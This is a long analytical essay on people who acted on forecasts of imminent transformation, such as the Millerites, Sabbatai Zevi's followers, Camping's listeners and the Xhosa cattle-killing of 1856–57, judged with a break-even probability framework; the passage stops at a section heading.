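# What happened to people who reorganized their lives around an expected imminent transformation

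## What acting on a forecast means and how to judge it

In the autumn of 1844 Leonard Hastings, a farmer in New Ipswich, New Hampshire, left a field of potatoes in the ground because he mistakenly expected Christ to return on October 22. A Jewish family that left Germany in 1933 gave up its home because it correctly expected life there to become impossible.

A transformation forecast is a prediction that ordinary life will soon end, collapse or change so much that existing plans lose their point. People who believed such forecasts have given away farms, stopped saving, dug shelters, decided against children and emigrated. Some people now make comparable changes because they have short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can transform the world to arrive within a few years. How such a decision turns out depends partly on whether the forecast comes true, and also on how much harm the act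 does if the forecast is wrong and how much good it does if the forecast is right. The amounts of harm and good differ enormously from one act to another.

Transformation forecasts fall into three broad kinds: the end of the world, the collapse of society, and sudden abundance. In a Pew Research Center survey, 10% of American adults thought that Jesus will definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Someone who expects the world to end this way has little to gain materially by preparing, since nothing they buy or store will be useful afterwards. People do live through a collapse, however, and food, skills or a foreign visa may then be worth far more than before. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, a well-known forecast of collapse, predicted widespread starvation. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, mentions it as one of the failed prophecies that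 sceptics hold against present-day warnings.

A forecast of abundance gives people a reason to save less or skip long training. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, which amounts to an unlimited lifespan. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, marked 7% of a list of Kurzweil's as correct, while Kurzweil has claimed 86%. Hopeful forecasts seem to attract fewer believers than gloomy ones, at least in American religion. Pew Research Center found that 20% of US adults expect Jesus to return after world conditions have worsened to a low point, and 3% expect him to return after they have improved to a high point.

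People who agree that the end is near can still disagree about what to do. Matthew Billet and other psychologists asked people in the United States and Canada how close the end is, whether humans or divine forces will cause it, how much personal influence they have over it, and whether the outcome will be good or bad. According to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a University of British Columbia news release, Americans who thought the end was near and blamed humans for it supported more extreme action against global threats. Those who thought God controls the end were less likely to support prevention.

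### Professing and acting

Far more people say they believe a forecast of transformation than act on one. In March 2012, the market-research company Ipsos surveyed 16,262 adults in 21 countries, and 14% agreed that the world would end during their lifetime (*One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World*, 2012). One in ten agreed that the Mayan calendar, which some said "ended" that year, marked the end of the world. In Billet's more recent sample of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third said the world would end in their lifetime. Yet Levy remarks that few people in 2012 seem to have made sure to visit their loved ones or taken out large loans they expected never to repay, and concludes that most of those who said the world would end did not really believe it.

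*Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022) distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people assert but seldom use. It argues that most widely shared false beliefs are reflective and rarely lead directly to costly action. Lee and Albarracín (2026), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, likewise describe the link between belief and behavior as often modest and dependent on context.

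Still, inaction is weaker evidence of disbelief than Levy suggests. The 14% in the Ipsos poll consists of 4% who agreed strongly and 10% who agreed "somewhat". "During my lifetime" may also mean forty years from now. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the world will end within forty years has no reason to borrow recklessly this year. Inaction shows disbelief only if acting would have benefited someone who did believe, and working out whether it would have takes some arithmetic.

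### The break-even probability

Compare acting on the forecast with carrying on as before. Let p be the probability that the forecast comes true. If it does, the person who acted is better off by B; if it does not, that person is worse off by C. The expected gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive when pB + pC is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Acting on the forecast is worthwhile if the chance of it coming true is higher than this. Doctors have long had the same rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold in Pauker and Kassirer's form, 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H). B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Thresholds in medicine range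 from very low to very high. A doctor may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*).

Actions based on transformation forecasts vary just as widely in how probable the forecast must be to justify them. Suppose a household spends $200 on stored food that would be worth $20,000 to it in a disaster. The break-even probability is 200/(20,000 + 200), or about 1%, so the household can think the disaster very unlikely and still be right to buy the food. Now suppose a household gives up a $300,000 house to improve its last months before the end, and values the improvement at $20,000. The break-even probability is 300,000/(20,000 + 300,000), or about 94%, so even an 80% chance of the end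 would not justify giving up the house. The benefit is small because the forecast leaves so little time to enjoy it.

Several factors can shift these figures, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add two to the medical rule. They divide the harm by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents, and multiply it by the weight the patient gives to harm. If thieves or floods would destroy a food store in half of all disasters, the store has half the benefit and its threshold rises to about 2%. Two households with the same savings and the same p may also reasonably choose differently if one dreads poverty more.

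The probability must also refer to a period. For a forecast with no date, we can use the annual hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the food keeps for ten years, an annual hazard of one in a thousand adds up to about 1% over its life, which is enough to justify storing it. But someone who gives up a house on an undated forecast must keep living without it after the months of better living run out.

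The rule gives no useful answer when B is infinite. In Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. A believer who thinks that giving up a farm will help secure salvation may therefore give it up even if the probability is very low. The same reasoning would justify any sacrifice that someone claimed would bring an infinite reward, however implausible the claim, so it cannot be used to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

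### Undoing, hedging and waiting

A reversible decision is one that a person can undo at small cost if the forecast fails. Reversibility lowers C and therefore the break-even probability. If the household rents out its house for a year instead of giving it away, and moving out and back costs $10,000, the same $20,000 worth of better months justifies the move if the forecast has at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

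A hedge protects against one outcome while leaving a person able to live with the others. The food store is a cheap hedge because the household can eat the food if nothing happens. Hastings could have hedged for free, since his neighbors offered to dig his potatoes and put them in his cellar, according to J. N. Loughborough's *A Potato Field*, an Adventist retelling from decades later. He refused, saying he would "let that field of potatoes preach my faith". He saw the crop in the ground as public testimony, which harvesting it would have undermined. Some sacrifices are easier to understand as messages to the neighbors than as preparation for the event.

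Another option is to wait. Economists have worked out the value of waiting for firms deciding when to build a factory they cannot resell. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a firm should make such an investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The familiar rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" omits the value of that information. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that under ordinary assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

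In the house example, suppose the household puts the chance of the end at 95%, just above its threshold of 94%. Giving up the house now has an expected gain of $4,000 (95% of $20,000, less 5% of $300,000). But suppose clear evidence will arrive halfway through the remaining months. If the household waits, it loses half of the better months if the forecast is right but keeps its house if the forecast is wrong. Waiting has an expected gain of $9,500 (95% of $10,000), so it is better than acting now, even though acting now passes the simple test. In general, if delay forfeits an amount D of the benefit, acting now beats waiting only when pD is greater than (1 − p)C. With these figures, the threshold rises to about 97%.

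All of this assumes that the evidence arrives in time to act on it. If a border may close before the danger is clear, waiting can lose the whole benefit of leaving. D is then as large as B, and the ordinary break-even probability applies again. Waiting is most valuable when the act is irreversible, the forecast will soon be tested, and acting will still be possible afterwards.

### Judging by foresight and by hindsight

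Rot destroyed most of the region's potato crop that autumn, and by spring seed potatoes sold for as much as $5 a bushel, according to *The Potato Patch Preaches*, a chapter of Adventist history. The autumn was mild, and Hastings's potatoes stayed in the ground until November without rotting. He had plenty to eat and sold seed to the neighbors who had laughed at him. Leaving the crop in the ground was still a bad decision, because he had known nothing about the rot when he refused their help, and his reason for leaving it turned out to be false.

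A good decision can also end badly, as when a patient dies in an operation that was worth the risk. People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, even when they mean to. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey with 692 participants. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but which kills 8% of patients. Some were then told that the operation had succeeded, and others that it had failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated a physician's decision to operate at 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

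Whether a decision was justified therefore depends on what the person could have known at the time. We have to judge both whether their probability was reasonable and whether they acted sensibly given that probability, since someone can reason well from an unreasonable one. If Hastings was certain of the date, he expected to lose nothing by leaving the potatoes, and his mistake was being certain. The formula should use the probability that the available evidence supported, however strongly the person believed.

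The outcome still gives some evidence of whether a decision was right, but how much depends on the act. If the true risk is just over 1%, households are right to buy a $200 food store even though nearly 99 in 100 of them will never need it, so an unopened store is no sign of a mistake. Giving up the house is reasonable only for someone who is at least 94% sure, and people entitled to that much confidence should be wrong no more than about once in seventeen times. When the date passes quietly, misplaced confidence is therefore a much more likely explanation than bad luck. The passing of the predicted date, or other clear evidence that the forecast was wrong, is called disconfirmation.

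### The evidence and how it misleads

Applying this to past cases requires knowing what people did, and the records are poor. Much of what historians know about the Millerites, the followers of the preacher William Miller who expected Christ's return in 1843 and 1844, comes from memoirs. Land (1994), in *The Historians and the Millerites*, notes that the participants wrote largely to defend themselves. The 1853 biography of Miller was meant to clear him of the charge of fanaticism. Loughborough organized his history around signs of God's hand in the movement and included a story about potatoes for that reason. Such accounts can leave out people's losses even when the facts they report are correct.

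Hostile accounts err the other way. American Heritage's *When Hereafter Was Now* links the difficulty of knowing what happened among the Millerites to their treatment in the religious and secular press. Clara Endicott Sears collected first- and second-hand memories for a book published in 1924, eighty years after the event, and its tales of fanaticism passed into American textbooks. The Adventist editor Francis Nichol rebutted them in 1944 and persuaded most historians, but Land reports that a later researcher accused him of sometimes deliberately misreading the evidence. The disagreement continues. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* describes many believers giving away or abandoning their property, while Levy finds only a few, largely anecdotal reports of Millerites who did anything that would leave them worse off if the world went on.

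Surveys reach people who would never write a memoir, but they mostly record what people say they believe, and social pressure can lead respondents to exaggerate their faith or play it down. Observing behavior does not fully solve this problem, because people also make sacrifices to impress others. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about religion in general.

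Researchers who join a group to study it can observe more, but they can also influence what happens. The most famous field study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, about a small group near Chicago that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) used newly opened archives to show that the researchers had fabricated psychic messages, and that Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted to having "precipitated" the climax of the story.

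Experiments are rare, but Augenblick and colleagues ran one in 2011 among followers of a radio preacher who had announced that the world would end on May 21. They offered each person either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, payable after that date. The choices were private and the money was real, so participants had nobody to impress and could lose money by pretending. However, the method requires a forecast with a date, and a choice about $500 has much lower stakes than a choice about a house.

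Survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted long enough to be studied, affects nearly all of these sources. Kelly argues that it has misled scholars about what failed prophecies do to religious groups, because surviving groups are much easier to find than those that fell apart. Individual stories are selected in a similar way. *The Potato Patch Preaches* tells of three farmers who left their potatoes undug in 1844, and all three benefited. One of them, Silas Guilford, dug twelve acres the following spring and paid off the mortgage he had taken out to support the cause. The author supposes there were other such fields, "but these are all I have heard of." A believer whose crop froze had less reason to pass the story on.

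## Giving up property and work before a predicted date

Leonard Hastings and Silas Guilford took their date from the movement that William Miller started. Miller, a farmer from Low Hampton, New York, had spent twelve years as a deist, believing in a God who created the world and then left it alone. In 1816 he returned to the Baptist faith of his childhood, and his deist friends challenged him to show that the Bible contained no contradictions. He spent two years comparing its verses and concluded that it also gave the date of Christ's return.

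Miller's main proof came from Daniel 8:14, which says the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took the sanctuary to be the earth, the cleansing to be its destruction by fire, and each day to mean a year. He counted from 457 BC, the date he accepted for a Persian king's order to rebuild Jerusalem, and subtracted 457 from 2,300 to get 1843. On the Jewish calendar as he used it, that year ended on March 21, 1844. According to American Heritage, he reached the same year by four other calculations.

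The agreement among Miller's five calculations is weak evidence because he did not fix his rules beforehand. Wait explains in *The End of the World* (1993) that Miller let "day" mean a day, a year, a thousand years or an indefinite period, and chose whichever meaning best fitted the history he knew. Land cites a count of at least fifty other interpreters who expected Christ between 1843 and 1847, but they drew on the same verses and a shared tradition of reading them, so their agreement added little. A minister in Poultney, Vermont, where Miller lived for a time, had settled on 1866 instead.

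Miller began lecturing in 1831. In 1839 he met Joshua Himes, a Boston minister with a gift for publicity, who gave the movement newspapers, camp meetings and an enormous tent. When his deadline of March 21, 1844 passed, Miller admitted his error but still thought the end was close. That August, at a camp meeting in Exeter, New Hampshire, believers adopted a revised calculation associated with the preacher Samuel Snow. If the Persian order came late in 457 BC, then 2,300 full years would end late in 1844, since the calendar has no year zero. Snow chose the Day of Atonement, which he placed on October 22. Miller did not endorse the new date until October 6.

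Farmers had planted as usual in the spring, when the movement had no date. Once it set one, they had about ten weeks to decide what to do with the harvest.

Estimates of how many people believed Miller's prediction range from 50,000 to hundreds of thousands. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, gives 50,000 in a piece based on an interview with the Harvard historian David Holland. Christian History Institute's *American Adventism* gives more than 50,000, with as many as a million others curious, and New England Historical Society's *William Miller Convinced Thousands of Millerites the End Was Near* gives 50,000 to 100,000. American Heritage's figure of hundreds of thousands probably includes many who only came to listen. About 10,000 people attended the first meeting in the big tent, and one commentator thought most of them were there out of curiosity. In a country of about 19 million people, the lower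 estimates amount to between one American in 400 and one in 200.

### What the Millerites gave up

Luther Boutelle, a Millerite lecturer from Groton, Massachusetts, described the last weeks before the predicted date in an 1891 memoir, reprinted in Boutelle and Edson's *Voices Out of The Silence*. Believers left crops in the fields and paid their debts. Many sold property to help others pay theirs, and some slaughtered their cattle and gave the beef to the poor. *Millerite Faith in Action*, part of an Adventist devotional collection, describes individual cases. A Philadelphia tailor named Hough closed his shop and put a notice on the shutters saying that the King of Kings would appear about October 22. Henry Bear let customers take his goods and refused their money because he expected to have no use for it. In New Hampshire, a newspaper reported that two justices of the peace had returned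 their commissions.

Some of these acts cost far more than others. Someone who pays a debt early loses only the use of the money for a while. Sylvester Bliss, a Millerite editor whom Boutelle quotes, wrote that believers mostly suspended business during the last ten days, less than 3% of a year. A farmer who abandoned his main crop could lose most of a year's income, and Guilford, whose farm was mortgaged, risked far more.

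Nobody counted how many people gave up their property or left their work. LeRoy Froom, an Adventist historian, writes in *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* that the believers "literally gave their all". American Heritage's *When the Hereafter Was Now* draws on a Millerite spokesman who recalled only that certain farmers and mechanics had left their work, against advice to neglect "none of the duties of this life". The leaders' advice was inconsistent, since Froom also reports that they told followers to place their property "on the altar".

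The Adventists regarded giving up property for Christ as devotion, so their wish to defend the movement did not always make them play down its losses. Boutelle says such acts showed the believers' faith and honesty. He and Froom may therefore have exaggerated the sacrifices.

Himes had a motive to play down his followers' losses, because newspapers accused him of living off them. *Thursday, November 7, 1844*, a transcript of press reports, describes his reply in the *Boston Post*. He denied that a woman had given the cause $2,000 and left her family poor, that a grocer had given $500, and that a carpenter had given all he had, about the same amount. He published letters in support and called most reports of poverty unfounded. Yet at the end of October, Himes had appealed in his own paper, *The Midnight Cry*, for committees in every town to provide for believers who had disposed of their property.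 He had no reason to publicize such a need unless it existed, so the appeal is better evidence of hardship than the mockery or the memoirs.

Newspaper editors had their own reasons to exaggerate, and Wait describes some who reprinted any good story against the Millerites without checking it. The details in Sears's collection of memories are also hard to rely on. Life Assurance Ministries' *More Reminiscences* (2022) reproduces her story of a woman in Springfield who boasted that the weeds had stood higher than the corn since her husband's conversion. That fits what Boutelle remembered. Sears also printed a report that many country people around Fair Haven, Vermont, cut down their apple orchards. That would have been a much heavier loss, since an orchard takes years to replace, but the report comes from a single informant.

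Supporters and opponents of the Millerite movement agree that some believers left crops standing and closed their shops. Probably a minority made large sacrifices, and many more lost a few days' or weeks' work. Even devout households could carry on fairly normally. American Heritage describes a Millerite family in Eastport, Maine, that apparently still kept hens, because the boy asked his mother why they did not kill them all and have a good feed before the end.

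### Robes and asylums

The most famous story about the Millerites is that they waited for Christ in white "ascension robes" on hilltops, on roofs or in graveyards. Nichol, their Adventist defender, found only hearsay and rumor behind it. In one report, John Shortridge of Pelham, New Hampshire, supposedly climbed a tall tree in his robe, tried to ascend, and broke his neck. The newspaper that reprinted the report noted that another paper doubted it, and even the original report said that Shortridge had long suffered from mental illness. American Heritage suggests that some of the people in robes may have been scoffers who dressed up to make fun of the believers.

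Nichol complained in *The Growth of the Millerite Legend* (1952) that encyclopedias and history books had repeated the tale for a century. It was still growing decades later. Land found a 1994 textbook claiming that some Millerites bought their robes on credit because Judgment Day would cancel the debt. Surviving accounts describe nearly the reverse, with Millerites hurrying to pay their debts.

A second story was that Millerism filled the asylums. In February 1843 the *Congregational Journal* claimed that Millerism's victims were filling the new New Hampshire asylum with "midnight shrieks". Wait compared this claim with the superintendent's figures. Millerism appears to have been blamed in eight to twelve of the asylum's 76 admissions up to June 1843. The superintendent attributed three of the following year's 104 admissions to it. He also said that firm believers arrived joyful, while those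 who half believed were sad and timid.

These numbers are small, but eight to twelve cases out of 76 is more than a tenth of admissions, so they do not rule out harm from the movement. The superintendent at Worcester, Massachusetts, likewise linked nearly 7% of a year's patients to Millerism, according to an extract from Ronald and Janet Numbers in Ellen White Investigation's *Millerite Insanity*. Doctors of the time readily blamed insanity on religious excitement, and some of these patients may have been ill already. According to Land, Ronald and Janet Numbers concluded that Millerites were no more prone to mental illness than their neighbors. The New Hampshire figures also stop in June 1844, four months before the date on which believers staked the most.

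### The winter afterwards

Believers who had left their crops had to get through a New England winter. Soon after October 22, Himes visited Waterbury, Vermont, and told believers there to prepare for the cold. One of them, Washington Morse, left the meeting and "wept like a child". Boutelle found about seventy believers living together in a large house, where they kept all their money in a milk-pan and paid for everything out of it. He advised them to separate and look after their own families, and they soon went back to their trades. *Tuesday, November 5, 1844*, a transcript from an unfriendly newspaper, reports that Himes urged an audience to go home and go to work.

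Most could return to work, because a tailor who closed his shop for two weeks still had his skills. They also had to face their neighbors' ridicule. *Thursday, October 24, 1844* describes a crowd outside a theater that parted to let Millerites leave and met them with scorn and laughter. The following spring, Guilford's wife begged him not to go up to the potato field because people had already ridiculed him so much.

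Many believers lost interest in the movement, and others joined the Shakers or the Quakers. Those who remained met at Albany in 1845 and later formed several churches, including the Advent Christian Church. Another group kept the date but decided that Christ had begun a spiritual judgment on October 22, as Taylor explains in *The Origins of Millerite Separatism*. This group became the Seventh-day Adventists, who had about 18 million members by 2015.

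Some people also rebuilt their working lives together. Benjamin Hall led a community of Millerites at Groton, and The Groton Herald's *Millerism* mentions a workshop built in 1850 that employed its members. The group later founded a colony in Wisconsin that lasted more than fifty years, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *When the Rapture Failed in 1844*.

### Why Hastings's potatoes survived

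Hastings had less at stake than Guilford. According to *The Potato Patch Preaches*, his main business was pasturing cattle that came up from Massachusetts for the summer, and he grew potatoes for his family and for sale. Losing the potato field would have meant a hard winter and less money, but he would have kept his farm.

The story comes from devotional books, and Loughborough published his version in 1892, forty-eight years after the harvest. *The Potato Patch Preaches*, from 1947, adds that Genevieve Hastings, the widow of Hastings's son Fred, confirmed it. Fred was eight weeks old when the Adventist leaders James and Ellen White visited the family, and *The Ellen G. White Letters and Manuscripts* dates that visit to 1849. He was therefore born more than four years after the harvest, and his widow could only repeat what the family had told her. Guilford's story reached print through a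 man who had heard it as a boy from Guilford's son. Both stories may well be true, but nobody wrote them down at the time.

If the stories about Hastings and Guilford are true, the weather saved both farmers' potatoes. *The Potato Patch Preaches* infers that the rot attacked potatoes dug early and spared those dug later. This is plausible, since growers today often leave potatoes in the ground for a couple of weeks after blight has killed the leaves, to avoid infecting the crop as they dig. Potatoes left too long will freeze, but Hastings had a mild autumn, and Guilford's field, near Oswego, New York, lay under early snow, which keeps the soil beneath it warmer. Guilford sold his crop in spring for $4.50 a bushel. A hard frost on bare ground could have ruined either man's potatoes, so Hastings took a bad risk and was lucky.

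### Three later and earlier predictions

In 1665 a young scholar, Nathan of Gaza, proclaimed that Sabbatai Zevi, a rabbi from Smyrna in the Ottoman Empire, was the Messiah. Jewish communities from Yemen to Amsterdam prepared to travel to the Holy Land. Glückel of Hameln, a merchant's wife in Hamburg, wrote in her memoir that many people sold their houses and land. Her father-in-law left his house and furniture in Hameln and moved to Hildesheim. He sent two large casks to Hamburg for the voyage, packed with linen and food that would keep, such as peas, dried meat and prunes. In September 1666 the sultan's officials made Sabbatai choose between Islam and death, and he converted.

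The casks stood in Glückel's house for more than a year before her in-laws asked her to take out the food so that it would not rot and spoil the linen. Her father-in-law waited about three years in all. Packing the casks was a reasonable hedge because the family could still use most of the contents, but leaving his own home was a much larger commitment.

In February 1666 Samuel Pepys wrote in his diary that he had heard of a Jewish man in London who was betting on the same belief. The man paid people £10 each in return for a promise of £100 if the rulers of the East recognized Sabbatai as king of the world within two years, and had reportedly laid out £1,100. Each bet was worth making if he put the chance above 10%. He could lose no more than his stake, whereas someone who sells a house in a hurry cannot know what it will cost to buy another.

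The Dami Mission, a South Korean church, expected the rapture, in which Christ takes believers up to heaven, on October 28, 1992. The press estimated that around 20,000 South Koreans shared this belief. Some left their jobs or schools, and some sold their homes and gave the money to the church. Police arrested the church's leader, Lee Jang-rim, a month before the date. Prosecutors accused him of taking about $4 million from followers and found that he had put hundreds of thousands of dollars into bonds that would mature in May 1993. A court convicted him of fraud in December 1992 and sentenced him to two years in prison.

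Keeping such bonds would have been a sensible hedge for a follower, but Lee hedged with money from people he had encouraged to keep nothing back. Himes had faced a milder version of the same suspicion when a New Hampshire newspaper mocked him for selling thirteen-week subscriptions when he expected the end within weeks. In October 1844, however, he gave away the last issue of the *Advent Herald* and made no provision for another.

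The experiment by Augenblick and colleagues involved followers of Harold Camping, the head of the California network Family Radio. Camping announced that the rapture would come on May 21, 2011. He calculated the year by dating the Flood to 4990 BC and adding 7,000 years, a thousand for each of seven biblical days. Family Radio paid for thousands of billboards, and some listeners bought their own advertising. Robert Fitzpatrick, a 60-year-old retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on posters in subways and bus shelters.

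Joel and Adrienne Martinez, another couple who believed Camping, gave up their jobs in New York and moved to a rented house in Orlando to hand out tracts and spend time with their small daughter. Adrienne was 27, had once planned to go to medical school, and was due to have their second child in June. The couple told National Public Radio that they had budgeted to have nothing left on May 21.

### Who bore the losses

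In all four cases the believers bore most of the losses, although their families often had no choice about sharing them. The leaders fared differently. Miller spent more than $2,000 of his own money on his lecture tours, and Wait finds that the profits from Himes's publishing went back into the movement. Lee still had savings. Camping kept his post at Family Radio after May 21, and when reporters asked about followers who had spent everything, he said the network was not in the business of giving financial advice.

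Fellow believers could soften the losses. Himes's committees spread the cost of a few families' generosity across the movement, and a group of seventy had pooled their remaining money in a milk-pan. Neighbors also gained from some of the losses, since Millerites had paid their creditors and given away beef. Donations spent on advertising were harder to recover because the money had gone to printers and billboard companies before the date arrived.

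Fitzpatrick and the Martinezes believed that a warning might save other people from damnation, and anyone certain of that could reasonably spend a great deal on it. Their mistake, like Hastings's, was being certain, but it left Fitzpatrick worse off than the Martinezes. The Martinezes had a baby on the way and no savings, but they were young enough to work for another forty years. Fitzpatrick had already retired and had little time to earn back $140,000.

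## Destroying what cannot be replaced

In 1856 and 1857, most Xhosa families, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, killed their cattle and destroyed their corn because they expected the dead to rise and bring better herds. When nothing happened, they had almost nobody to borrow food from, because their neighbors had done the same. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 40,000 people starved. Robert Fitzpatrick, by contrast, lost his savings, but the shops of New York were still full of food the day after the predicted rapture.

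Xhosa families got milk, meat, hides and fuel from their cattle, according to South African History Online's *cattle killing movement*, and also used cattle to pay marriage gifts, fines and tribute. A family that killed its herd lost much of its food and most of its savings at once.

### Lost wars and sick cattle

By 1856 the Xhosa had been losing land to the neighboring Cape Colony for more than forty years. Britain annexed about half of their remaining country in 1847 and named it British Kaffraria. In another war, from 1850 to 1853, British troops burned the crops and captured all the cattle they could find. Sir George Grey, who arrived as governor in late 1854, began placing British magistrates over the Xhosa chiefs.

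In 1853 a ship carrying Friesian bulls brought lungsickness to the Cape, a contagious and incurable cattle disease that killed slowly and horribly. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Owners fenced off their herds, drove them into the mountains and burned the surrounding pasture, but an infected animal could look healthy for a long time, and some herds collapsed eighteen months after the danger seemed over. Most Xhosa believed that witchcraft or the anger of the ancestors caused serious disease. In 1855 at least five prophets in the infected districts told people to kill their cattle and stop planting.

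In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about sixteen, began to prophesy near the Gxarha River, in territory the Xhosa king Sarhili still ruled. The historian William Gqoba published the fullest Xhosa account in a newspaper in 1888, and Bradford and Qotole (2008) translated it into English in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*. In Gqoba's telling, Nongqawuse and another girl were scaring birds from the fields when they met two strangers, who gave the names of men long dead. The strangers said that people who practiced witchcraft had tainted all the living cattle. If the Xhosa killed every animal, threw away their stored grain and stopped cultivating, the dead would rise with new cattle, and fresh food would fill the grain pits. To prepare, people were to dig bigger pits and build new houses and cattle enclosures. A great storm would sweep anyone who refused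 into the sea.

The first date, in mid-August 1856, passed without any sign of the dead. Sarhili explained that believers had been selling their cattle when they should have sacrificed them. A family that sold its herd at least had money to buy grain. After August, believers sacrificed each animal first and then sold the hide for a nominal sum, so following Sarhili's explanation left them with less to live on. Further dates passed in November, January and February. *An Economic History of the Ciskei, 1848-1900* (Lewis, 1984) describes five or six thousand people gathering near Butterworth on January 6, 1857, where they learned that they must wait for the February new moon. In some districts believers were by then in their second season without a crop. The movement ended after a last disappointment in May.

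### Counting the losses

J. B. Peires, whose book *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) is the most influential history of the movement, estimates that the Xhosa slaughtered 400,000 cattle. He takes this number from a letter that the colonial official Charles Brownlee wrote in January 1857, four months before the killing stopped. The estimate of 40,000 deaths comes from a Cape newspaper and an Anglican bishop. Neither figure comes from a count, though both agree with Peires's own estimates.

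The number of people driven into colonial labor is better documented. By the end of 1857, 29,142 Xhosa had registered for work in the Cape Colony. Peires thinks at least 40,000 left home in total, since others crossed the border illegally or found refuge with neighboring peoples.

He also says that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed the prophecy. He calculates this in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) from seven chiefdoms of British Kaffraria, where only 16.6% of the men counted in January 1857 were still there in December. He counts the missing men as believers. Some believers also stayed, which would raise the true share, but some unbelievers must have fled, and these were the seven most affected chiefdoms. Lewis cites a trader's remark that Sarhili's own people, across the Kei River, had killed less than half as many cattle as those in British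 Kaffraria. The 85% figure is therefore probably too high for the Xhosa as a whole.

### Why killing the herd looked cheap

Some of the slaughter made sense even without a prophecy. People could not eat the meat of cattle with lungsickness, and the law forbade them to sell the hides of animals that had died of it, so an owner who killed his cattle early salvaged some of their value. Sarhili at first kept his corn and apparently killed only in herds where the disease had appeared.

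Lungsickness also made obeying the full prophecy seem much less risky. A family with ten cattle might expect to receive twenty if the prophecy is true. If its animals are safe from disease, killing them gains ten cattle if the dead rise and loses ten if they do not, so the break-even probability is 50%. If the family expects the disease to kill nine of the ten anyway, obeying gains nineteen or loses one, and the break-even probability falls to 5%. Even someone who thought Nongqawuse was very probably wrong could then have expected to gain, on average, by killing their cattle.

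But a family's last cow is worth much more than its tenth, because it gives milk and may rebuild the herd. Nongqawuse also told people to destroy their stored grain and not to plant again. Lungsickness could not harm grain, although drought and blight had already damaged the crops. Suppose that obeying a false prophecy means starvation, and that the family would give 200 cattle to avoid starving. Obeying is then worthwhile only if the probability that the prophecy is true exceeds 200/(19 + 200), or about 91%.

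Expecting nearly every animal to die was probably also a mistake. Peires estimates that lungsickness killed more than 100,000 cattle. If the Xhosa then slaughtered 400,000, the disease had killed roughly a fifth of the total. It would have gone on to kill more, and nobody recorded all the earlier deaths, but hundreds of thousands of animals were still alive after more than a year of the epidemic. Owners who had watched a chief lose 96% of his herd had reason to fear the same for their own, and they could not have known the average loss.

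Normally, a family that lost everything could turn to others. The Xhosa held the head of a homestead responsible if someone starved nearby, and taught small children to share each morsel. These customs protected individual families from misfortune, but they failed when most homesteads ran out of food in the same months. The Millerites of 1844 were far safer because they were a small minority in a country where everyone else had brought in the harvest.

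### Losses for people who did not believe

Xhosa believers thought the new cattle would not rise until all the old ones were dead, so they believed anyone who kept a cow was delaying the resurrection for everyone else. Each time a predicted date passed, they grew angrier at those who refused to kill their cattle. The Millerites, by contrast, did not think a farmer who dug his potatoes in 1844 could delay Christ's return.

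Lewis writes that by October 1856 Sarhili was seizing cattle from people who had not obeyed and apparently giving them to those who had. Gqoba recalled relatives threatening each other with stabbing-spears. The younger brother of Soga, a wealthy unbeliever, died defending the family's herds. In one chiefdom, seven of the ten leading councillors eventually gave in and slaughtered their cattle. Gxabagxaba, a rich councillor of Sarhili's, said that he was killing his cattle on his chief's orders and did not believe the prophets. Peires reports that he went insane and died soon afterwards.

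Unbelievers could not count on the colonial government for protection. When one group fled to a military post, the chief commissioner, John Maclean, suspected they were the advance party for an attack and ordered them evicted.

Those who kept their cattle then had to guard them from the hungry. Gqoba described something like war between the starving and those who still had food, with thieves raiding fields and cattle enclosures. Other unbelievers had no food, because lungsickness had killed their herds before they could decide whether to slaughter them. When they begged from relatives, they were taunted as if they were believers who had killed their cattle, and asked where the new ones were.

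A few unbelievers did well. Some of the old councillors came out of the famine with enough money to buy plows, wagons and oxen. Bradford and Qotole note that others joined armed bands under colonial command that drove the surviving believers off their land. But Grey's government took most of the country, and the children in believing families, who had made no choice, lost their food and homes.

### Who was to blame

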